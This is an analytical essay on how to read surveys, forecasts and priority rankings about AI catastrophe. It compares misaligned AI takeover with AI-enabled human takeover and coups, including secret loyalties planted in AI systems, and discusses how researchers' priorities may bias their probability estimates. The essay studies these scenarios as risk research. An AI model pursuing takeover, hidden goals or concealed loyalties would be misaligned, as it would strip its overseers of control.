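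Writers concerned mainly about misaligned AI sometimes quote these totals as if they measured that risk alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Amodei's range among estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, although it notes in the same entry that the range includes "intentional misuse". If a third of Amodei's total came from misuse and the rest from loss of control, the list should give about 7% to 17%.

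*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same range to support a claim about misaligned AI. But Amodei was estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could happen in many ways. The same passage cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The survey question didn't mention misalignment either, and respondents had to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task would exist.

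The 38% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2023. The survey also shows why you can't work out a risk's share by dividing one headline figure by another. Different groups of researchers answered different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people asked about AI advances in general, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Among the 661 asked about human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

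Dividing the second mean by the first would attribute 120% of the risk to loss of control, and dividing the medians would attribute 200%. Both results are impossible, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, or the two groups may have differed. Answers to such questions can depend heavily on the wording. In a related study that the paper describes, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

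In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it emphasised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. That fairly describes the general version of the question, but not the version about control. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A total probability is enough for that purpose, but not for comparing misaligned takeover with misuse.

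More carefully worded totals have the same limit. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presented forecasts of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and of a catastrophe on that scale directly caused by AI. Comparing the two shows how much of the overall danger forecasters attribute to AI, but not how they would divide AI's share among the three risks. Some forecasters may also have taken "directly" to exclude a nuclear war that AI only made more likely.

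### Conditional shares

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these eventually leave humans extinct or powerless. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse.

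The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misaligned AI scenarios 50% between them. This is more than the sum of the three scenarios' medians, which is at most 37.5%, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. If three people each give 60% to a different misaligned AI scenario and nothing to the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, even though everyone gives misaligned AI 60%. Anyone who wants a group's median for misaligned AI has to add up each person's answers before taking the median.

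The 50% applies only if a catastrophe happens, so someone who gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and someone who gave it 60% could both have answered 50%.

The survey also had no separate scenario for AI-enabled human takeover. Some respondents may have put it under misuse and others under "other", so the results don't show its share.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was meant only to find out "if something goes wrong, what do respondents think that was?", according to a reply in its discussion. It didn't ask which interventions to favour. Readers could still treat the shares as a guide to where to work, because the survey's stated purposes included helping to prioritise research on risk scenarios.

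Clarke, Carlier and Schuett recommended more study of the less familiar scenarios because of both how likely respondents thought they were and how little they had been studied. Respondents thought the scenarios about equally likely, but the one about a single hostile superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the rest. The researchers cautioned that the continuing disagreement could mean that progress on these questions is hard.

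These results are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and 69% of respondents had already become less worried about the single superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Opinions also varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The more recent splits, such as Scott Alexander's from 2026, are individuals' estimates and don't show what the field as a whole believes.

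### Percentages of answers

Some figures look like newer conditional shares but are counts of votes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the general extinction question from Grace's survey. Their median answer was 10%, and 88% of their answers named "rogue AI" as the most likely primary cause. That doesn't mean rogue AI makes up 88% of the risk, or 8.8 of the 10 percentage points.

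That would be wrong, because Kauk told each model to choose exactly one of four causes. A model that gave rogue AI 40% of the risk and each of the other causes 20% would name rogue AI every time. If every model gave those shares, rogue AI would get all the votes, and malicious use would get none despite having 20% of the risk. Malicious use got almost no votes in Kauk's results, but that doesn't show that the models would give it a negligible share of the risk.

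The four categories also don't match the usual three risks. One, "AI race", includes competition that leads people to hand control to AI systems, which other forecasters might count as misaligned takeover. Human takeover has no category of its own. Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs" and that the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

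The same problem affects surveys of people. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use). The abstract reports that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks".

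The 3% is a share of people, and it shows only what they put first. A researcher who gives human extinction a 10% chance might still put fake news first, because it is already happening. In Grace's survey, more than a third of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The two surveys reached different people, but their results would be compatible even if both groups held the same opinions.

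The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%). Combining these with existential risk would give about 10%, or somewhat less if the team put some answers in more than one category. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that "we should be careful not to read too much into these results". Even so, they advise policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. A count of people's greatest worries can't support that advice without evidence about how large each risk is and what work on it would achieve.

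Some survey results include both a percentage of people and a percentage chance. In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. Someone skimming the result might remember it as a 40% chance of catastrophe. If everybody answered the question, the other 60% gave a chance below 5%, so the median was below 5%. The report also found that 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, which is the share of people who expected it, not the chance of it happening.

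Even specialists in forecasting can mislabel a percentage. In a 2025 report on LEAP, its panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics discussing *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what fraction of the panel would say, in 2030, that a rapid scenario best matched what had happened. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the average expert's prediction of other panellists' answers. One critic knew of no way to turn such predictions into probabilities of the scenario.

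### Levels of concern

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports how much concern 1,345 researchers thought 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the five scenarios they most often said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
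| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

The engineered viruses are close to what this field calls misuse, and the authoritarian rulers are related to human takeover. Grace's team warns that a scenario might be "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and that the results can't show which, so their tie at 73% doesn't mean that the two are equally likely or equally harmful. Deepfakes may come first because they are almost certain to spread, and engineered viruses may rank high because a single one could kill millions. Because of the word "deserve", a respondent could also choose "extreme" for a scenario that seemed to be getting too little attention.

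Agreement scales are even further from probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 AI experts, out of 1,090 people emailed. Despite the title, the results are ratings of how strongly people agreed with nine statements. For example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

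Those two percentages add up to 120%, so if every expert rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Agreeing with both is reasonable, because someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could think that researchers should worry about it and also that people who put the chance at 50% are exaggerating. Whether a risk is "overstated" depends on what other people have claimed, so the 43% may include experts with quite different estimates of their own.

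A few survey questions separate importance from the value of extra work. Grace's team summarised an argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, which is one version of the alignment problem, and asked researchers three questions about it. Of the researchers, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other AI problems. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

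An article could quote the first result to show that AI researchers take alignment very seriously, or the third to show that they see no special reason to work on it. Both would be accurate, because researchers can think a problem is important but also think that it is too hard for extra work to achieve much, or that the work can wait.

### Estimates of danger presented as priorities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks. It reports how likely 272 experts thought each of 24 risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, and after each round they saw one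 another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The 24 probabilities aren't shares of a total. They add up to more than 200% because the risks overlap and several could cause a catastrophe in the same five years. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%) and "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%). Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

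Dividing each figure by the sum would produce shares that depend on how the study categorized the risks. "Power centralization" had an 18.0% chance of catastrophe, so its share would be below 9%. If the study had split the other risks into twice as many categories with similar probabilities, that share would have been roughly half as large. The category is also much broader than human takeover, because it includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. And a loss of $100 billion is tiny compared with a permanent dictatorship.

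The paper explains that the study's prioritisation rests on "perceived danger, not on a cost-benefit analysis of addressing each risk". The experts didn't estimate how tractable each risk was, and the severity ratings don't account for how many people already work on it. This is less clear from the study's title, which suggests a ranking of where people should direct their efforts, and from MIT's public page about it, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces the results as showing which risks "matter most".

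A convention in risk management makes this mix-up more likely. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and divide their efforts in proportion to it. Even when this rule divides a whole workforce correctly, it can be the wrong way to place the next worker, as with risks A and B earlier.

The experts also gave estimates for a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and by 8 points to 9% for AI misalignment. These reductions may not show what extra work would achieve. Saeri and colleagues point out that the larger reductions may reflect greater tractability, measures already under way, or simply a higher starting point. Like Bensinger's question about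 a huge research effort, the estimates also concern a whole programme of work rather than one more worker's contribution. The experts may have imagined different programmes, because the survey deliberately kept the description short.

The study contains a second ranking. All the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. These are percentages of experts, but they are close enough to the chances of catastrophe that a reader could confuse the two. The rankings differ greatly for some other risks, such as overreliance on AI, which was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but could choose any risk as a top concern.

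### Wishes for more or less effort

In Grace's survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did. Their answers depended on how much effort they thought society was already making. The figure also doesn't single out any of the three risks. The survey's definition of safety research included policy research and work to make AI systems easier to understand, and one version included reducing bias.

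A survey before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked about each risk separately. Attendees rated whether people working on existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each risk, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78 and misaligned takeover scored −0.14. Forty-three of them wanted more or much more effort on human takeover.

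These scores can't show which risk the attendees thought was more likely. The one probability they were asked for was of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. That covered every cause, not just AI, and they didn't have to divide it by cause. Suppose an attendee gave misaligned takeover 20 of those 25 percentage points and human takeover the other 5. If the two were equally bad and equally tractable, and 600 people worked on the first and 36 on the second, the next person would do about four times as much good working on human takeover. That attendee could sensibly ask for more effort on human takeover while thinking it only a quarter as likely as misaligned takeover. One respondent commented that their answers focused mainly on neglect.

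The average for misaligned takeover also hides a disagreement. Attendees who expected AI to be able to automate most jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into it, and those who expected this later leaned strongly towards fewer. People with earlier dates may have given it higher scores because they thought misaligned takeover was more likely, or just because they thought there was less time left to work on it.

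After the results came out, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that presenting them as the opinion of the field's leaders would mostly amplify what one community already believed. Kulveit said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, which Kulveit guessed represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of that community had also written memos promoting human takeover as a priority, and the organisers had put these on the reading list before surveying the attendees.

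Kulveit also thought attendees had read "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have imagined the whole field growing and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another.

This ambiguity could change the sign of an answer. Suppose misaligned takeover now gets 80 units of effort out of 100 and human takeover gets 5, and two attendees agree that the ideal would be 90 and 30 out of 150. An attendee thinking about amounts would answer "more" for both risks. An attendee thinking about proportions would answer "less" for misaligned takeover, because its share falls from 80% to 60%, and "more" for human takeover, whose share rises from 5% to 20%. They want the same allocation, but the second attendee's answer lowers the score for misaligned takeover. Both would answer "more" for human takeover, so the ambiguity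 is a bigger problem for misaligned takeover's −0.14 than for human takeover's +0.78.

An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group and that some had seen the agenda and the memos before answering. The organiser thought this had influenced the answers, but less than Kulveit implied, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably finished the survey before reading them. The organiser didn't have full data on whether people read the memos before or after taking the survey, so the size of the effect is unknown. The reply didn't address the two readings of "on the current margin".

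According to the organisers' summary, attendees also broadly agreed in their memos that risks from aligned AI, including concentrated power, "could be equally important to alignment" and deserve much more attention. Since the call for more attention is about effort, the evidence for how large attendees thought the danger was is the quoted phrase, not the +0.78, though "could be" is weaker than saying that the risks are equal.

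### Rankings and problem lists

MacAskill separately surveyed 16 people at the same summit. They ranked nine areas by priority while imagining that they were "allocating a highly capable person" who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth.

The question is unusually clear because it specifies one extra person and sets aside differences in that person's skills. Quoting only its opening, about ranking the areas "in terms of priority", could still mislead. The result shows where these 16 people would send the next worker, but not that they thought human takeover more likely than misaligned takeover. Because it is only a ranking, it also doesn't show how far apart they placed the two. MacAskill attached "massive caveats" about the tiny sample and the probable bias in who filled in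 the form. Both surveys drew on the same meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

The ranking most people see is probably 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems. In March 2026, power-seeking AI came first, extreme power concentration second and catastrophic pandemics third. 80,000 Hours uses "most pressing" to mean the problems where an additional person can do the most good, given how society already divides its effort.

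The list's order therefore depends partly on how many people work on each problem, as the fourth check in the test would show. 80,000 Hours says that if working on its top problems were common sense, "we'd need to derank them". Preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours puts at about a 500th of the funding for climate change. Such gaps affect the order, so climate change could be doing more harm than a problem ranked above it. The order also depends on value judgements, such as how much future generations and animals matter, and 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that it is wrong in some ways.

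80,000 Hours has warned about this for years. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) describes the organisation's question as what somebody should do with their career "on the margin", and calls that qualifier "crucial". But readers can easily miss the warning when somebody copies the list into a slide or an article without the explanation.

When 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list, it said in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that it was "not sure how likely or severe" they could be. It added that they might still be a more important problem to consider working on than AI takeover, especially because so few people worked on them. If many more people took up the problem, it might become less pressing. Citing the high ranking as evidence that power grabs are likely would attribute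 to 80,000 Hours a forecast it declined to make.

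## Checking whether an author's priorities have shifted the author's probabilities

Even when readers know what a figure measures, the author's priorities may have altered it. Suppose a researcher gives AI-enabled human takeover a 5% chance and decides to work on it because few other people do. A year later the researcher gives it 15%, despite having learned nothing new about its likelihood. This is leakage, where a judgement about whether a risk deserves work shifts its stated probability. Leakage can also lower a probability, for example if someone leaves biosecurity because it is well funded and gradually comes to think that biological attacks are unlikely.

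### What researchers say about their own priorities

People who work on AI risk often explain in public why they chose their subject. Someone who says "my probability is probably too high because this is what I work on" is admitting that their priorities have shifted their probability. Other explanations can sound like the same admission but aren't. Someone who says "I chose this risk because few people work on it" is talking about effort, which is compatible with any probability. Someone who says "I have thought less about the other risks" is warning that their comparisons are rough, without indicating which way they err.

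Many of these explanations are about where effort should go. In the survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, one respondent called all the risks extremely important and added, "my answers here focus primarily on which ones seem most neglected". The question was about where to add resources, so neglect was relevant. Another respondent wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. A third wanted more work on human takeover, partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. These answers would show leakage only if, say, the second respondent had also lowered the probability of a biological attack by more than the agencies' work justified.

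Karnofsky explained his focus on misaligned AI more fully in 2023, at the end of *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thought misaligned AI was likely unless people took specific steps to prevent it (probability), he saw real hope of avoiding it (tractability), and he thought it "underrated" compared with the worry about who builds powerful AI first (attention). He listed these reasons separately, and nothing in the essay suggests that the lack of attention raised his estimate of the probability.

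Other statements concern what the speaker has thought about. Christiano told Filan in 2021, "I think most often about alignment", and then described other ways AI could go badly. Of those, he was most scared that AI might change how people work out what they want, leaving them content with a future they would once have rejected. Davidson made a similar disclaimer when comparing coups with terrorism. These remarks are a reason to trust each researcher's comparisons less than his estimates for the risks he knows best, but they aren't evidence that he overrates his own subject.

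Some people admit that their views may be distorted, but by something other than a risk's neglect. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked whether a family stake worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars might bias him. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said listeners should consider "ways in which my views might be distorted", as they should with anyone. But a financial stake in an AI company has nothing to do with neglect, and it would be more likely to make AI look safer than more dangerous.

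The clearest admission is in *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a forum post by someone who had once considered a career in AI safety. The author concluded that biased thinking had caused most of their belief in the risk. Their skills in mathematics and computer science already offered money, enjoyment and respect, so all they still lacked was "cosmic significance", which they would have if AI threatened humanity and they could help to stop it. This is close to leakage, because the appeal of the work raised the author's estimate of the risk, although the work appealed to them because it offered meaning rather than because too few people were doing it.

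The author also blamed language that makes software sound like a person with intentions, and a reluctance to write very small probabilities because so many zeros look absurd. The author then suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective may be less than 1 in 10^50. That estimate concerns the value of the work, not just the size of the danger. Finding a bias in an estimate doesn't show what the estimate should have been, and this one is so extreme that the author may have overcorrected.

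People also mention social pressure as a cause. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) describes feeling pressure to accept Soares's argument that a common way of estimating AI risk is biased because it multiplies the probabilities of several necessary steps. Sempere wanted to give the argument some weight without treating the matter as settled. In a forum discussion, someone who had studied cognitive biases for years wrote that people deeply involved in the subject have "plenty of emotional reasons to believe in doom", including loyalty to their group and a wish to be proved right. The same person was also strongly tempted to overrate arguments that AI is safe, because then everyone could get on with building it.

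Very few people, if any, have publicly admitted that a risk's neglect distorted their estimate of its probability, and none of the people quoted here has. This is only weak evidence that such distortion is rare, because people may not notice it in themselves, and admitting it would weaken the case for the work they want others to join.

### How a priority could turn into a probability

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012) describes attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. "How likely is a human takeover?" is very hard to answer, so someone who has just changed career to work on the problem may instead answer the easier question "How strongly do I feel that people should be working on this?"

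One of the best-known demonstrations comes from a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a short sketch of a student called Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly, liked puns and science fiction, and had little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and a third estimated how many students each field had.

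The students who were asked about likelihood judged resemblance instead. Their rankings were almost identical to the resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, though the third group estimated that only 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% were in humanities and education. The sketch was also poor evidence, since a psychologist had supposedly based it on personality tests that the students themselves distrusted.

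Kahneman and Frederick also discuss a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students still had their love lives in mind when they judged their happiness. A researcher who spends the day arguing that a risk is neglected may still have that argument in mind when asked how likely the risk is.

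Leakage could also come from knowing one risk in much more detail than the others. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event can make it seem more likely. In one experiment, they asked Stanford students about the causes of deaths in the United States. The table shows the average answers.

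| Cause of death | Judged as a whole | Judged in parts, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% (heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33%) |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% (accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11%) |

Splitting natural causes of death into parts made them seem about 1.3 times as likely, and splitting unnatural causes made them seem about 1.7 times as likely. A researcher who has spent two years writing scenarios for a coup has a long list of ways one could happen, but perhaps only a short label for a biological attack. The coup might then seem more likely than the attack, even if the scenarios contain no evidence about how often coups succeed.

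Detail can also make estimates more accurate. More than 90% of deaths in the United States were natural, so adding up the parts improved the students' estimates for natural deaths, even though it made their estimates for unnatural deaths worse. Someone who had forgotten that the head of an AI company could stage a coup should raise their estimate when a scenario reminds them.

The effect also depends on what the details are. Listing different routes to a catastrophe tends to raise a forecaster's estimate of its probability, because any one of them would be enough, while listing steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, because the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. The reviewer who gave misaligned AI a 2.6% chance by multiplying five guesses might have reached a higher figure by listing five separate ways for AI to take over.

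How often people come across a danger also affects how likely they think it is. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare how common different causes of death were. Strokes killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of the participants thought strokes were more common. The researchers traced such errors partly to how often people encounter a cause of death and how memorable it is. Specialists in biological weapons read about outbreaks every week, and everyone remembers COVID-19, but nobody has lived through a coup carried out by AI systems.

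According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a forum post that reviews research on these biases, experiments find modest biases on single tasks, but these can compound in complex problems. For example, if a forecaster multiplies five probabilities and each is 10% too high, the result is 61% too high.

Most participants in these experiments were students judging things in which they had no stake. None were AI researchers, and none had chosen a career because of the answer. The results show that leakage is possible, but not whether it happens among people who study AI risk or how large it is.

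We can still work out how much an effect of this size would matter. If dwelling on human takeover made it seem 1.7 times as likely, a forecaster would raise a 6% estimate to about 10%. If the same forecaster gave misaligned takeover 10% and thought both equally bad, human takeover's share of their combined risk would rise from 38% to 50%. This error is substantial, but much smaller than concluding that human takeover must be 17 times as dangerous as misaligned takeover because a seventeenth as many people work on it.

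### Other reasons for specialists' high estimates

In 2023, Scott Alexander listed estimates of the risk from AI in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. The average person working on alignment gave about 30%, while the median machine-learning researcher in Grace's survey gave 5–10%. Priorities shifting people's probabilities would produce a gap like this, but so would several other things.

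The simplest explanation for specialists' higher estimates is that people choose to work on risks they already think are likely. Suppose 100 researchers out of 1,000 give misaligned takeover a 30% chance and the other 900 give it 5%. If only the first 100 go to work on it, the specialists' average will be 30% from their first day, compared with 7.5% for all 1,000, though nobody has changed their mind. The specialists' figure may still be too high, because people who overestimate a risk by chance are more likely to devote a career to it.

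The same sorting could make the other group's estimates too low. One participant in a forum debate pointed out that professional forecasters who come to think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely may leave to work on AI safety, so those who remain will tend to be less worried. The same participant doubted that safety researchers exaggerate the danger for money or status, because people who wanted those things could find many better careers. Another participant replied that safety researchers' job security and status depend on the risk being high. Both could be right, since people who didn't enter the field for gain might still have something to lose by deciding that the risk is small.

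Specialists may also know more. They have read more arguments and seen more experiments, and outsiders may give low estimates because they have never looked closely. But when specialists disagree, they can't all be right, even if they are all experts. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, MIRI staff gave far higher probabilities than people who named other organisations. Most people in both groups worked on AI risk, so working on it can't explain the difference.

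The arguments people happen to hear can also skew their probabilities. Sempere worried that organisations such as MIRI develop and spread arguments for AI risk, while no equivalent organisation looks for arguments against it. If so, someone who fairly weighed every argument they heard would still end up with too high a probability. The arguments people hear about the risk of human takeover may also be one-sided, because with only a few dozen people working on it, few critics have examined the case in detail.

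Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, offered another explanation for why neglected risks might get high estimates, even if priorities have not shifted anyone's probabilities. He suggested that when people first hear of a possible threat to humanity's survival, they may reasonably give it something like a 10% chance. If they can then study it properly, there is perhaps a 90% chance that they will become less worried. They stay worried about the risks that are too hard to analyse.

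Suppose ten risks each start with an estimated probability of 10%, and good evidence is available for only five. After some years of research, people will probably have dismissed four or five of those, while the other five will still be at 10%. The highest estimates will then belong mainly to the risks that nobody could study well. Garfinkel thought this might largely explain why people worry more about misaligned AI than about climate change, for which scientists have tested models and historical data. He didn't think the worry was irrational, because a danger that nobody can rule out may deserve attention. A neglected risk might also keep its first rough estimate because few people have tried to improve it.

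### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

We can't tell from a single estimate which explanation is right, but changes in a person's estimates can help. The table lists what we should expect under each explanation.

| Observation | If priorities have leaked | If people chose a risk they already thought likely | If specialists know more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone starts to work on a risk | The estimate rises without a new argument | The estimate was already high | The estimate changes in either direction, for reasons the person can explain |
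| A large donor enters the field | The estimate falls by more than the extra work justifies | It falls only by as much as the work justifies | It falls only by as much as the work justifies |
| Someone leaves the field for family reasons | The estimate drifts back | The estimate stays put | The estimate stays put |
| Specialists show outsiders their evidence | Outsiders move little | Outsiders move little | Outsiders move towards the specialists |

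The second row needs care, because new money can make a catastrophe less likely by paying for useful work. To judge how much the money should change a person's estimate, we need to know how much they think the work reduces the risk. One alignment researcher, for example, gave a 40% chance that AI would kill everyone, and a 60% chance if the existing alignment community stopped work. By those estimates, the whole community's work lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. If news that one funder had withdrawn raised the researcher's estimate from 40% to 65%, the lost work couldn't account for the full 25-point rise.

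Such changes are easier to identify over days than over years. The number of technical AI safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but AI systems also improved enormously, so a change in anyone's estimate over those years could have many causes. An announcement such as the $160 million grant to Resolution would be a cleaner test if forecasters had recorded their estimates the week before and the week after. Even then, a forecaster who cut their probability of misaligned takeover from 20% to 10% might sincerely expect the new organisation to halve the risk, so it would be necessary to ask why they changed their estimate.

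An experiment could avoid most of these problems by copying the survey about happiness and dates. Half of a group of AI researchers, chosen at random, would rate how neglected each risk is and then estimate its probability. The other half would answer in the opposite order. Both halves would have similar careers and knowledge, so if the first half gave neglected risks clearly higher probabilities, the order of the questions would have to be the reason. A null result would be less informative, because researchers who have thought about neglect for years may have it in mind whichever question comes first.

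Karnofsky's public statements allow a rough version of the test. In the 2023 essay he feared that people generally overrated the danger of power imbalances compared with misaligned AI. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that his own community had been "a little over focused" on misalignment and should pay more attention to power grabs. He still thought misaligned AI was the bigger risk, however. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much, and probably at least as bad.

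This is weak evidence that Karnofsky kept the two quantities separate. He gave no probabilities on either occasion, so a smaller shift would not show. The essay was also mainly about which countries or coalitions would lead in AI, a broader topic than human takeover, and he was comparing the dangers with the attention of different groups of people.

We learn less than we might expect from the fact that someone has held the same estimate for many years. Garfinkel observed, partly from personal experience, that people find it harder to change a view the longer and more publicly they have held it. He therefore suggested that people who want to defer to experts in a long debate might give extra weight to junior academics. A reader replied that newcomers can be too easily impressed by fashionable ideas, and Garfinkel agreed that junior people often know less. His best guess was to trust people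 who had studied a subject for at least a few years but less than a couple of decades. Many people meet that standard for misaligned takeover, but few do for AI-enabled coups, because most of the detailed work on coups is very recent.

### Testing the case for human takeover

Advocates of work on human takeover have reasons to emphasise it that don't depend on how likely it is. Davidson and colleagues stressed its neglect when they announced their report on coups. They also suggested that if the danger of AI takeover did not persuade the world to slow AI development, the danger of coups might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals. This could be good strategy, but it gives someone who mainly fears misaligned AI a motive to make coups sound likely. We can check whether these motives have shifted the advocates' probabilities by looking at the other reasons they give.

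In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Davidson gave several reasons to think AI-enabled coups could happen. He pointed out that there were more than 200 successful military coups around the world in the second half of the twentieth century, and that new military technologies have often let small groups overpower larger ones. He also called secret loyalties "strictly more plausible, technically speaking" than AI systems developing hidden goals by accident, because somebody would be working hard to create the loyalties and hide them. These reasons would be just as strong if ten thousand people were already trying to prevent coups, so they don't depend on how neglected the risk is.

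Both points are weaker evidence about probability than they may appear. As Davidson acknowledged, most of those coups took place outside mature democracies, so the historical rate can't simply be applied to the United States. The comparison with hidden goals concerns what is technically possible. A secret loyalty also requires someone willing to plant it and able to avoid being caught, whereas an accidental goal requires no human plot. Secret loyalties could therefore be easier to create and still be the less likely cause of a takeover.

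In the AXRP interview, Davidson estimated about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and roughly the same for AI takeover. He called the coup figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as planting secret loyalties, or that it would work. Giving each of those two steps a 40% chance produces 16%, which he treated as roughly in the same range as 10%.

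While explaining this, Davidson began to think the figure should be higher, because either a company or a head of state could stage the coup. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the total would be 29%. *Support Theory* would lead us to expect a higher estimate when someone lists the routes separately. But the increase would also be correct if the original 10% had left out one of the routes, and we can't tell from the interview whether it had.

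The comparison between the two risks is harder to defend than either number. Davidson divided coups into routes and steps but gave AI takeover a single figure. If he had listed the ways AI systems might take over, that figure might have risen too. The coup estimate also covers just one country. Anyone who cited the two 10% figures to claim that human takeover and misaligned AI takeover each make up half of the danger would be relying on a comparison Davidson made in passing.

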